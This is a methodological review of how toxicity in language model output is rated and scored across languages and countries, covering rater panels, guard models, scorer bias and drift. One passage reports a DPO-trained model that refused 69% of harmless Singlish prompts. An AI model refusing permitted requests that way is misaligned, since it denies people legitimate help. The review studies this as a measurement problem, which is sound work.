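People decide which of a model's answers are toxic, either by judging them directly or by supplying the ratings that train an automatic scorer. When researchers show the same contentious texts to people in several countries, the majority verdicts of two countries typically differ on a fifth to a quarter of the texts. Nationality explains part of this, but much of it is ordinary disagreement between individuals. A toxicity finding may therefore fail to carry over because norms differ, or may only appear to fail because each country had too few raters.

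### Separating language from culture

Many multilingual studies recruit one group of raters per language, so a difference between languages could come from the language itself or from the society its raters live in. The Arabic raters for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, came from Morocco, Egypt and Jordan, which the paper mentions as a possible reason why agreement varies between its languages. A single Arabic score would hide any differences between the three countries.

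One country can also use several languages. Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, studied 3,323 hateful comments in English, Chinese and Malay from pages and forums centred on Singapore. A language model labelled whom each comment attacked and how, and Ferrara measured how much the labels depended on the language with Cramér's V:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N(\min(r,c)-1)}}$$

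Here χ² measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if language made no difference, *N* is the number of comments, and *r* and *c* are the numbers of rows and columns in the table of counts. V is 0 if the languages have the same pattern and 1 if they differ as much as possible. V was 0.25 for the group under attack, 0.15 for the threat that the group supposedly posed, and 0.08 for the moral values in the comment. People writing in different languages attacked somewhat different groups, but for similar reasons. But the model worked from English machine translations, which may have removed some differences in tone and moral vocabulary.

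To separate language from culture, a study needs at least one comparison of each kind:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| English in Australia and Singapore | Language, apart from local usage | Country |
| Tamil in India and Singapore | Language, apart from local usage | Country |
| English and Malay in Singapore | Country | Language and, to some extent, ethnic group |

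Bilingual raters make the last comparison easier to interpret, because the same people can judge some texts in each language. Without them, a difference between raters can easily be mistaken for a difference between languages. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models answer questions about pictures in six Asian countries and territories, reports an agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) above 0.9 for English prompts in Korea but only about 0.5 for Korean ones. A contractor had recruited the raters for the English prompts, while nine of the paper's co-authors rated the Korean ones, so the gap may have nothing to do with the language.

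### How judgements differ

Some insults only make sense to people who know about the target. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) describes the Aya red-teaming data. One of the Filipino prompts in that data is a question about why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. An outsider may not realise that the Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out.

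Local history can also affect what people judge toxic. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, showed people in five countries a meme about arriving "just in time" for New Year in Cologne. Only the German raters judged it hateful. Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints from New Year's Eve 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and these set off a dispute about refugees.

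Breaking a taboo can cause offence without any rude words. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds almost the same as the phrase for attending a funeral, so a chatbot that politely recommends a clock as a present may upset people. For this reason, Parrish and colleagues have raters judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately. Toxicity is usually defined as rude or disrespectful language, which doesn't cover such advice, so a study should decide beforehand whether to count it.

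Many of the Korean prompts in Pluralis come in an honorific and a casual version, because the level of formality affects how severe a remark seems. English has no direct equivalent to this distinction.

Friends may say things to each other that would be unacceptable in public. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a study of Icelandic blog comments, raters considered whether each comment would be appropriate among strangers, acquaintances and close friends, at school, and in parliament. The study's hate speech category was based on Article 233(a) of the Icelandic penal code, so a study based on another country's law could label the same comment differently.

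Reclaimed words are even harder to judge. Many people use "queer" as a neutral or proud description of themselves, while others still hear it as an insult. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that communities' attitudes towards reclaimed language are mixed, so one member's opinion doesn't reliably show what other members think.

### When several countries judge the same texts

CREHate, the dataset from *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023), contains English posts that people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled as hateful or not. Multi3Hate varies the language as well as the country, with memes in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin for raters in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. Both studies gave raters the United Nations definition of hate speech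 and used the majority vote of at least five people as each country's label.

| | CREHate | Multi3Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,580 posts | 300 memes, each in five languages |
| Raters | 1,061 | 445 |
| Agreement between two countries | 74% to 84% | 67% to 78% |
| Average over all pairs | 79% | 74% |
| All five countries agree | 56% | 44% |
| Alpha within each country | 0.34 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.47 |

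These figures make the cultural gap look larger than it is, because two small panels from the same country would also sometimes disagree. If 70% of a country's people would call a post hateful, the majority of a random five-person panel would call it hateful 84% of the time, and two such panels would agree only 73% of the time.

Both teams checked for this by drawing random panels from the raters of all countries combined. In CREHate, random panels agreed on 81% of posts, compared with 79% for the average pair of countries. Grouping raters by country therefore lowered agreement by only about two points on average, but by seven points for Singapore and South Africa, the pair that disagreed most. In Multi3Hate, the average drop was five points, and the largest, between the United States and India, was 12. Random panels that mix five nationalities only approximate two panels from the same country,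 so the real effect of nationality may be somewhat larger.

The way raters were recruited may also contribute to the differences between countries in CREHate. The British, Australian and South African raters came from one online platform, the Americans from another and the Singaporeans from a third. The Singaporean raters' judgments tended to differ most from those of the other countries, and they also agreed least among themselves.

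The two studies give different accounts of why countries disagree. In CREHate, two authors sorted 400 disputed posts by likely cause and most often chose sarcasm, followed by personal bias on divisive topics. Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain the disagreements between those countries. About 85% of the explanations were cultural, such as different norms about minorities, and only 5% pointed to language errors. But people asked why two cultures disagree will probably look for cultural reasons, and CREHate's list of causes didn't include cultural norms.

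D3CODE covers far more countries. For this dataset, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate how offensive 4,554 English comments were. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment. To test whether people agree more with their own region than with the rest of the world, the team calculated

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement with people outside it}}$$

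The ratio was 1.36 in Sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 in North America, but 1.04 in the Indian region and 1.00 in the Chinese-influenced region. In the last two, region barely predicted whom people would agree with. Agreement within regions was very low everywhere, between 0.09 and 0.14, partly because the team deliberately chose many contentious comments.

The team also grouped people by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. One of the six groups had a ratio of 1.46, higher than any region's, but another had only 0.75. Moral values can evidently matter as much as geography, though they don't divide people into consistently like-minded groups either.

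Half of the D3CODE raters received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half used their own. The published comparisons between regions combine the two halves. Analysing each half separately would show whether a shared definition makes ratings more similar across regions.

### Global and local harms

The Aya red-teaming data contain 7,419 harmful prompts that native speakers wrote in eight languages. The writers marked each harm as global if people everywhere would recognise it, or local if understanding it takes cultural or historical knowledge. Overall, 34% are local, but the share ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino, with English at 42%. English is unlikely to have more than twice as much local harm as Arabic. The writers probably interpreted the instructions differently, so the shares are weak evidence about the cultures.

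The more useful result concerns transfer. Aakanksha and colleagues trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Aya model with only global safety prompts, only local ones, or both, and had GPT-4 judge the responses in six languages. These are the shares of harmful responses after fine-tuning followed by DPO:

| Safety prompts in training | Tested on local harms | Tested on global harms |
|---|---|---|
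| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on global harms reduced local harms by 59% compared with the original model, so a model can learn to avoid harms it has never seen in training. Training on local harms worked best on both tests. This is harder to explain, especially because adding global prompts made the results worse. After fine-tuning without DPO, the three versions differed by less than two points on either test.

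GPT-4 may also have missed some of the harm. In a sample of responses from the model trained on both kinds, GPT-4 flagged 14% as harmful, while native speakers flagged 31%. The team suspects it may overlook local harms more often than global ones, in which case the local results are too favorable.

In *Safe at the Margins*, a study of Singlish, an English-based creole with Chinese, Malay and Tamil influences, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) also found that local training reduced toxicity elsewhere. They trained a model for Southeast Asian languages on text from Singaporean forums. The most balanced version used fine-tuning and then KTO, a preference-tuning method that needs only a good or bad label for each response. Toxic responses to unsafe Singlish prompts fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, according to a classifier built for Singlish. On ToxiGen, the rate fell from 19.5% to 5.9%. The abstract gives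 the Singlish reduction as 99%, which seems to refer to refusals, but the reported toxicity rates give a reduction of 83%.

Measuring toxicity alone would have been misleading here. A version trained only with DPO gave toxic responses to 7.4% of the unsafe prompts, but it also refused 69% of the harmless Singlish ones. This is a clear example of what Dan and colleagues warn about, that detoxification can suppress legitimate dialect. The DPO data contained only unsafe prompts, so the model could score well in training by refusing everything.

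Local varieties of a language may also need their own categories of harm. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents RabakBench, a set of 1,341 Singlish texts labelled in six categories, four of which have two levels of severity. The category for general misconduct, for example, separates socially unacceptable conduct from illegal conduct. Six people fluent in Singlish labelled 50 texts, and the team then chose three language models whose labels agreed well with theirs to label the whole set.

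The team translated the Singlish texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil and kept the original labels. This is convenient for testing filters across languages, but the labels are only correct if an insult is equally harmful in all four languages. The dataset therefore can't show whether Singaporeans judge the same remark differently in Malay and in Singlish.

### One definition or many?

A single definition makes results easier to compare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers applied Twitter's own policy to 540,000 tweets in eight languages, with three people judging each tweet. They agreed most on the more extreme hate speech and only moderately on tweets near the boundary between hateful and not hateful. People can therefore apply one policy in many languages, at least to clear cases, which a company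 needs in order to check whether a product breaks the company's rules. But speakers of each language judged different tweets, so the study doesn't show that they all drew the line in the same place.

The main objection to a shared definition is that it reflects the norms of whoever wrote it. Raters who use the same definition can also still disagree. In Multi3Hate, the proportion of memes judged hateful ranged from 51% in the United States to 63% in China, so raters in those two countries must have disagreed on at least 12% of the memes. Supporters can reply that a shared definition makes this difference easier to interpret, because if each country had used its own, we couldn't tell whether the Chinese raters were stricter or had answered a different question.

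The argument for defining toxicity locally is that a score should reflect how the people who read a text would judge it. A product for Korean users ought to meet Korean standards of politeness, even if nobody elsewhere would notice the difference. Local definitions make scores much harder to compare across countries, because a rate of 10% in Korea and 10% in Mexico may refer to different things. This hardly matters to a company that only wants to know whether its Korean product has improved.

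A more serious objection to purely local definitions is that a majority may consider contempt for a minority normal. The countries in Multi3Hate agreed least on memes about transgender people, with average agreement of 61% and only 42% between the United States and China. Under local definitions, majority opinion in each country would determine whether such a meme counted as hateful, and the people it targets might have little influence.

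One approach is to give particular weight to the targeted group's own judgement. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared raters from targeted groups with outsiders and found that outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than group members did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. Asking the group therefore won't always lead to stricter labels, and it won't settle every case, because members of a group disagree among themselves.

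The compromise is a common core with local additions. *Translating Safety* (Peppin and colleagues, 2024), a policy paper from the lab behind the Aya data, recommends raters with experience of different languages and cultures, and uses the same distinction between global and local harms. The local additions can be very specific. In Pluralis, fewer than 1% of the combinations of text and picture appear in more than one country's set, although neighbouring countries share some. Ferrara's results also offer some support for this approach, since the reasons for hostility varied less between languages than the targets did.

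It is better to choose the core by type of harm, such as threats and direct insults, and keep the disputed examples than to keep only texts on which every country agrees. Requiring agreement would discard 44% of CREHate and 56% of Multi3Hate, and more with each country added. The remaining texts would be the easiest cases, so findings would appear to carry over better than they do. Combining a core with a local part is probably the best of the three approaches for testing generalisation, as long as the two parts have separate scores, because a detoxification method may well succeed on one and fail on the other.

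### Who speaks for a culture?

Most of these studies use nationality as a stand-in for culture, which misses differences within countries. In CREHate, labels also differed significantly by race, gender and education. *Who and What?* (2026) found that hateful words influenced older raters' labels more than younger raters' labels. A study by Salminen and colleagues, cited by Davani and colleagues, found that judgements of online hate vary more between individuals than between countries.

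Small panels can miss important groups. Pluralis had four raters each for Hindi and Tamil in India, and all eight were Hindu. Religious insensitivity was a more prominent source of inappropriate content in the Indian prompts than in those from other countries, so Muslim or Christian raters might have judged many of the answers differently.

Multi3Hate accepted only people who identified with a single culture, had the matching nationality and had spent most of their lives in the country. Such strict rules sharpen the contrast between countries, but they also exclude many migrants and their children, who may be both frequent targets of abuse and a large share of a product's users.

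A panel is best treated as a sample of opinion in a country, and readers need to know who was in it. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that only eight of 51 multilingual benchmarks reported who their raters were. The raters behind Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, are also undocumented.

### Running a rater study

Recruitment should start from the people who will read the model's output. Within each country, the study should set quotas for the groups most likely to disagree or to be targets, and use the same platform everywhere if possible. The number of raters per text depends on the question. If a share *p* of the population would call a text toxic, the typical error in estimating it from *n* raters is

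$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 70% of people in a country would call a text toxic, the share estimated from five randomly chosen raters has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. With 20 raters, it falls to about 10 points. Five raters per text in each country may be enough to compare average toxicity over hundreds of texts, but not to show that two countries disagree about a particular text.

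The guidelines should have annotators judge separately whether the text is rude, whether it attacks a group, and whether it would be acceptable in the setting where the product will be used. Small changes in the wording of a question can affect the labels. *ToxiREX* asked whether a comment *might* be considered toxic, and gives this as one reason for its high toxicity rate. Bilingual speakers should check that words such as "offensive" are equally strong in each translation.

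A pilot with about 50 texts per country will show where people misunderstand the instructions. The team should then clarify those instructions but leave differences of opinion alone. If it keeps rewriting the rules until everyone agrees, the ratings will no longer reflect cultural differences.

Raters also need a way to say that they don't understand a text. In D3CODE, people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose this option for about 6% of comments, versus 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese-influenced region. The comments were in English, so one might expect the opposite. Some people may be more willing than others to admit confusion, so the team should report these answers by country before removing them.

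Agreement needs measuring both within and between groups. Raw percentages can mislead because some agreement occurs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In Multi3Hate, American raters judged 51% of memes hateful and Indian raters 60%, so chance agreement is 0.51 × 0.60 + 0.49 × 0.40, or about 50%. Their observed agreement of 67% gives a kappa of 0.34. For the United States and Germany, which agreed on 78%, it is 0.56. Shuffling the raters between countries many times, much as both teams did with their random panels, then shows how low agreement could fall without any effect of nationality.

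Very high agreement between raters is also worth checking. Parrish and colleagues report agreement values from 0.91 to 1.00 in Bangladesh and Singapore, about twice those in CREHate. The answers may have been unusually clear-cut, or the raters may not have worked independently.

The final dataset should keep every rater's label, because a majority vote over all raters would hide disagreement between countries. For example, half of the raters in both India and the United States might call one text toxic, while 90% in India and 10% in the United States call another toxic. Both texts average 50%, but the countries disagree only about the second. For each model, the report can give the average share of raters in each country who found its output toxic, along with the spread.

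Rating toxic text can harm raters, and those whose judgement matters most may have to read abuse of their own group. Raters should know what they will see before they agree, and be able to stop at any time without losing pay. The contractors for Pluralis limited working hours or screen time, rotated tasks, and offered counselling or a confidential support line. CREHate paid raters more than £9 an hour and gave them access to online therapy. Raters' personal details also need protection. Davani and colleagues set no recruitment quota for non-binary people because collecting that information is unsafe for raters in many countries.

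## Checking the automatic scorer in each language and over time

Automatic scorers make different mistakes in different languages, and their makers can change them without telling anyone. Equally toxic texts can therefore get different scores in German and Italian, and the same text can get different scores in 2020 and 2023. A few hundred human labels per language are enough to measure the mistakes and often to correct for them. In some languages, though, even recent scorers are so bad at telling harmful from harmless text that no correction would help.

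### Measurement equivalence

A scorer has measurement equivalence if the same score means the same degree of toxicity in every language compared. The idea comes from psychological testing, where scores from two versions of a test are comparable only if both measure the same thing, as Shukla and colleagues explain. Without measurement equivalence, a difference in scores between two languages may come from the scorer rather than the model.

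Suppose that 10% of a model's output is toxic in each of two languages. The scorer catches 80% of the toxic texts in both, but it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless texts in the first language and 10% in the second. Let π be the true share of toxic texts, *s* the share of toxic texts that the scorer flags (its sensitivity) and *f* the share of harmless texts that it flags (its false positive rate). The share of all texts that it flags is

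$$p = \pi s + (1-\pi) f$$

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts flagged | 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% | 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8% | 0.90 × 0.10 = 9% |
| **Reported toxicity** | **9.8%** | **17%** |

The second language looks over 70% more toxic, although there is no difference in the model's output.

The same errors distort the measured effect of detoxification. If training halves the true share to 5% in both languages, the reported figures fall to 5.9% and 13.5%, a reduction of 40% in the first language but only 21% in the second. The method then seems to have transferred badly, even though it worked equally well in both languages. Absolute reductions (3.9 and 3.5 points) are less misleading here, because the scorer's errors affect them only through the difference between *s* and *f*.

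False positives distort toxicity probability even more, because one among a prompt's continuations is enough to count the prompt as having produced toxic text. If a model wrote 25 harmless continuations for every prompt and the scorer's mistakes were independent, toxicity probability would be 1 − 0.98²⁵, or 40%, in the first language and 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%, in the second. Real mistakes probably cluster on certain prompts, which would lower both figures, but a small difference in false positive rates can still produce a much larger difference in toxicity probability.

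### Correcting for the scorer's errors

If we know *s* and *f*, we can solve the equation for the true share:

$$\pi = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

For the first language this gives (0.098 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), and for the second (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10). Both come to 10%. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when language models judge other models' answers.

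In practice, *s* and *f* come from a sample of texts with human labels, so they are uncertain too. If the scorer rates *n* texts, and people have labelled *m*₀ harmless and *m*₁ toxic ones, the standard error of the corrected figure is roughly

$$\frac{1}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{\pi^2 s(1-s)}{m_1}}$$

With 5,000 scored texts and 200 labelled texts of each kind, toxic and harmless, the 95% interval is 10% ± 2.6 points in the first language and 10% ± 5.6 points in the second. About nine-tenths of the variance in the second language comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, so it is better to label more harmless texts than toxic ones. Labelling 350 harmless and 50 toxic texts narrows the interval to ± 4.6 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten texts of each kind first and using the results to choose the split.

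A team should also consider doing without the scorer. If people judged 400 randomly chosen outputs in the second language, the estimate would be 10% ± 2.9 points, which is more precise than the corrected figure. The correction is useful when the scorer is accurate, or when a team can reuse the same labels for many models.

However, applying the first language's error rates to the second gives (0.17 − 0.02) / 0.78, or 19%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 17%. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the proportion of toxic texts changes, as long as the scorer's errors depend only on whether a text is truly toxic. Fiedler (2026) tested this condition in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using language models to judge answers to exam questions. On biology questions, *s* − *f* for one judge was 0.38 with answers from one model but only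 0.09 with answers from another. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on one model's answers could make the better model look worse, with no sign of the problem in the confidence interval.

The scorer's error rates could easily change in a detoxification study. After training, a model may stop swearing but still write veiled insults, which most scorers catch less often. Using error rates measured on the old output would then exaggerate the improvement. The safest course is to label some output from before and after training in each language.

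The formula also becomes unreliable when *s* and *f* are close. If they differ by only 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of ten points in the result.

When toxicity is rare, even a good scorer can overstate it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes a case where one text in a thousand breaks the rules, and the scorer catches 90% of the violations but wrongly flags one harmless text in a thousand. The reported rate is then almost double the true one, and about half of the flagged texts are harmless. Many current chatbots produce so little toxic text that their scores probably have this problem.

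Another method, prediction-powered inference, needs no separate error rates. People label a random sample of the output under study, and the scorer rates both the sample and everything else. The estimate is

$$\bar{y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

where the first term is the share that people judged toxic in the sample and λ is a weight chosen to reduce the variance. If people find 12% toxic in the sample, and the scorer flags 19% of the sample but 17% of all the output, a λ of 0.5 gives 11%. This held up much better in Fiedler's simulations when the judge was weak. It requires new labels for each model, and Lee and colleagues point out that it can be biased if the labelled texts aren't typical of the rest.

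### Why German texts scored too high

In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) ran Perspective API on about 1.2 million German tweets and 1.5 million Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The median toxicity score was 0.132 in German and 0.026 in Italian. To check whether the German tweets scored higher because German users were ruder, they machine-translated those tweets into English and scored them again, and the median fell to 0.012.

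Translation could have removed some insults. *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) cites evidence that machine translation from Brazilian Portuguese into English lowers toxicity scores, especially for very toxic comments. But translating a sample of 10,000 Italian tweets into English hardly changed their scores, while scores in a German sample fell by a median of 0.085. Italian tweets translated into both German and English also scored higher in German.

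Nogara and colleagues found the same pattern in Wikipedia text, which is rarely rude in any language. They compared summaries of about 12,000 pages that exist in both German and English, and the German ones scored higher. Tweets from German-speaking countries also received oddly repetitive scores, with just ten values, identical to eight decimal places, making up more than a tenth of the total. This looks like a fault in the scorer, but the team found no letters or words that explained it.

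At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator who relied on the service would have removed about ten times as many of the German tweets as of their English translations. The study has no human labels for the tweets, so we can't tell how far the scores were from German readers' judgement. Its results describe the service as it was in 2022 and 2023.

Jain and colleagues used the same service to score German output for PolygloToxicityPrompts, and they count German as a high-resource language. If the fault affected their scores, the true gap between high- and low-resource languages is larger than they reported. The Hindi insult that scored far lower than its English equivalent shows an error in the other direction, so Hindi output in the same study might be even more toxic than its scores indicate.

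### Language models as scorers

A language model can score text in any language it understands, using whatever definition the researcher puts in the prompt. *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) tests how well this works by adding human labels to its transcreated prompts in 28 languages. The translators replaced American references with local ones where they could. Of the prompts that came from RealToxicityPrompts, half are toxic in themselves and half are mild but had led to toxic text.

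For most languages, the team added 50 to 100 local prompts that contained no swear words and were hard to translate into English. The paper's example from Thailand is a question about the role of a monarch, which seems harmless elsewhere but could lead to an answer that offends Thai readers. For each prompt, the translator wrote a harmless continuation and GPT-4 wrote a toxic one.

Three professional raters judged toxicity from 1 to 5, and seven other categories, such as insults and microaggressions, from 1 to 3. They could consult a shared set of values in doubtful cases. Their agreement averaged 0.62 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts a disagreement between 1 and 3 more heavily than one between 1 and 2.

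In May 2024 the team gave the same task to ten language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and the safety classifier Llama Guard. Llama Guard matched the raters' labels more often than the other nine, but it came second to last on kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. This can happen because some labels are much more common than others. If raters find no self-harm in 90% of texts, a scorer that always answers "none" is right 90% of the time but has a kappa of zero.

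Llama Guard also flagged almost none of the harmless continuations, while Gemma 2B wrongly flagged up to 40% of them. Llama Guard's low false positive rate means little, though, because it also failed to detect insults and general toxicity. *BabelSafe* (2026), a later comparison of 11 guard models, avoids rewarding such scorers by highlighting low false positive rates only for models that catch at least half of the unsafe content.

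GPT-4 Turbo came closest to the raters, with an average kappa 0.22 below the raters' agreement with one another. All ten models recognised violence and sexual content more easily than microaggressions or bias, and many gave the lowest or highest label when people had chosen the middle one. Agreement with the raters was up to about 10% lower in languages with fewer resources than in those with more. This trend needs some caution because the paper's table puts English at resource level 5 but Standard Chinese at 1, which looks like a mistake.

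Newer models may well do better. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that, in English, language models matched human ratings more closely than older classifiers did. A team still has to check the newer models in each language.

One quick check requires no human labels. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) has language models classify the same texts in Urdu and in English translation, then counts those that a model flags only in English. McNemar's test can show whether the changes run mainly in one direction:

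$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

Here *b* is the number of texts flagged only in English and *c* the number flagged only in Urdu. If *b* is 120 and *c* is 40, the result is 40, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. This shows that the scorer flags the two versions at different rates, but the translation could explain part of the difference.

### Translating before scoring

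Many languages have no toxicity classifier of their own, so a researcher might translate each text into English and use an English classifier. Bell, Sánchez and colleagues tested this approach on human-labelled comments and posts in 17 languages in *Translate, then Detect* (2025). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

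| Alternative to translation | Translation did better in |
|---|---|
| A classifier trained on other kinds of text | 13 of 16 languages |
| A classifier trained on the same kind of text | 3 of 7 languages |

The first result is somewhat biased towards translation, because the team used the test data to pick the best combination of translator and classifier for each language, and there were more combinations to choose from than direct classifiers. When they used one multilingual classifier throughout, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

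Translation helped most in languages with plenty of web text and good translation systems, so it could widen the difference in accuracy between languages. Researchers most need it in languages that lack these resources.

Some language models also refuse to translate toxic text, which leaves the classifier with no translation to score. Llama 3.1 refused most often in Thai. After further training on translation, the model refused less in every language and produced a valid translation in every case that people checked. That training also made toxicity detection more accurate in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with more resources.

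Bell and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 to judge toxicity directly. In six of the seven languages with the fewest resources, translating the text and using an ordinary English classifier worked better. The result comes from a single Llama model with eight billion parameters, so it may not apply to much larger models.

Translating every text into English and scoring it with the same classifier doesn't guarantee measurement equivalence, because the translator may preserve insults from Spanish but lose them from Amharic. A high AUC doesn't guarantee it either, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores within a language. Halving every Amharic score would leave the AUC unchanged, but far fewer Amharic texts would pass a threshold of 0.5.

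### How guard models did in 2026

Developers increasingly use guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe requests or answers, and some of these cover more than a hundred languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested three guard models, an ordinary toxicity classifier and a word list in 11 languages, using sentences that native speakers had written or checked. The harmful sentences express hate without slurs or swear words, and the harmless ones only look hateful, for example because they quote an insult in order to reject it.

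| | English | German | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless texts flagged | 26% | 31% | 29% | 20% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful texts missed | 9% | 16% | 63% | 77% |
| PolyGuard: harmless texts flagged | 61% | 65% | 69% | 57% |
| PolyGuard: hateful texts missed | 1% | 6% | 16% | 40% |
| PolyGuard: AUC | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Individual native speakers: balanced accuracy | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

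Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the hateful texts a person labels correctly and the harmless texts they label correctly. For yes-or-no decisions, it equals AUC. By this measure, 51 of the 55 combinations of scorer and language did worse than native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless sentences hateful.

The Hindi column shows why both error rates matter. Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the hateful Hindi texts, but it flagged fewer harmless texts in Hindi than in any other language, so a report on false positives alone would suggest that Hindi speakers got the best treatment. PolyGuard caught 60% of the hateful Hindi texts and flagged 57% of the harmless ones. With a difference of only about three percentage points between those rates, the correction formula would turn an error of one percentage point into an error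 of about 30 points.

The ordinary classifier failed differently. Its typical score for harmless sentences ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. Because the threshold was 0.5 in every language, it missed more hate in French and flagged more harmless text in Portuguese.

These sentences are deliberately difficult, and the guard models were built to judge requests to chatbots, so their error rates on ordinary model output should be lower. Sabadin and Harding also work for a company that builds safety-detection systems. Still, the contrast between languages is hard to dismiss. Larger models did much better than a small one in nine languages but barely better in Arabic and Hindi.

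Developers' own tests show similar gaps. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its multilingual guard missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi, in a test that used the same 1,709 conversations in all 17 languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how a guard could raise false alarms by learning to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), the benchmark for African languages, also found that every family of guard models scored highest in English.

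Testing on real traffic can reveal errors that don't show up on a balanced test set. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) ran several guards on 3,000 randomly chosen Polish prompts to chatbots. People then checked every prompt that a guard had flagged, using that guard's own definition of unsafe content.

| Guard | Prompts flagged | Flagged prompts that were unsafe | Harmless prompts flagged |
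|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 2.8% | 78% | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 10.8% | 14% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 19.4% | 11% | 17.2% |

Measuring unsafe prompts with Qwen3Guard would have given a rate of 19%, although only about 2% of the prompts were both flagged and truly unsafe. The small Polish model did far better, but its developers ran the test. Nobody checked the prompts that no guard had flagged, so we don't know how many unsafe prompts each guard missed.

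### When the scorer changes over time

When RealToxicityPrompts was rescored in 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell by nearly half. Pozzobon and colleagues found that about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, while only 232 went the other way. Of the 25,000 sentences originally in the top quarter of the toxicity scale, only about 5,200 remained there.

Small changes in scores can reorder a leaderboard. On HELM, rescoring changed the share of continuations labeled toxic for only 13 of 37 models but produced 24 changes of rank, because a model's rank can also change when other models' scores do.

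Changes to the scorer also distorted comparisons between detoxification methods. The baseline figures in a paper on a method called UDDIA came from a 2021 paper that used an older version of the scorer. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the texts, UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236, but it compared less well with the other methods than before, because its original advantage had come partly from being scored with a newer, more lenient version.

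Rescoring only the continuations creates another error. Many researchers still use the 2020 labels to select the toxic prompts, but the newer version of the scorer rates thousands of those prompts as harmless. Those prompts lead to milder continuations, so the model looks less toxic than it would if the same version had scored both prompts and continuations.

All this evidence is in English. Retraining a scorer could change its scores a lot in one language and hardly at all in another. Comparing scores from different dates would then make the change in the scorer look like a difference between languages.

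Calibration can make results less dependent on the scorer's version. It uses human labels to estimate how likely people are to call a text toxic at each score. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) reports that Perspective API began giving many comments much lower scores in May 2022. With calibrated scores, one method of estimating weekly toxicity on three platforms gave similar results for the versions before and after this change. The paper also found that, of the comments with a score of 0.5, people called fewer than half toxic. It recommends a separate calibration for datasets on which the scorer makes different kinds of errors.

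### Replacing Perspective API

Perspective API closes at the end of 2026, and Jigsaw isn't offering direct help with moving to another tool. Researchers who want to know how a new scorer compares with Perspective should score the same texts with both before then, in every language they study.

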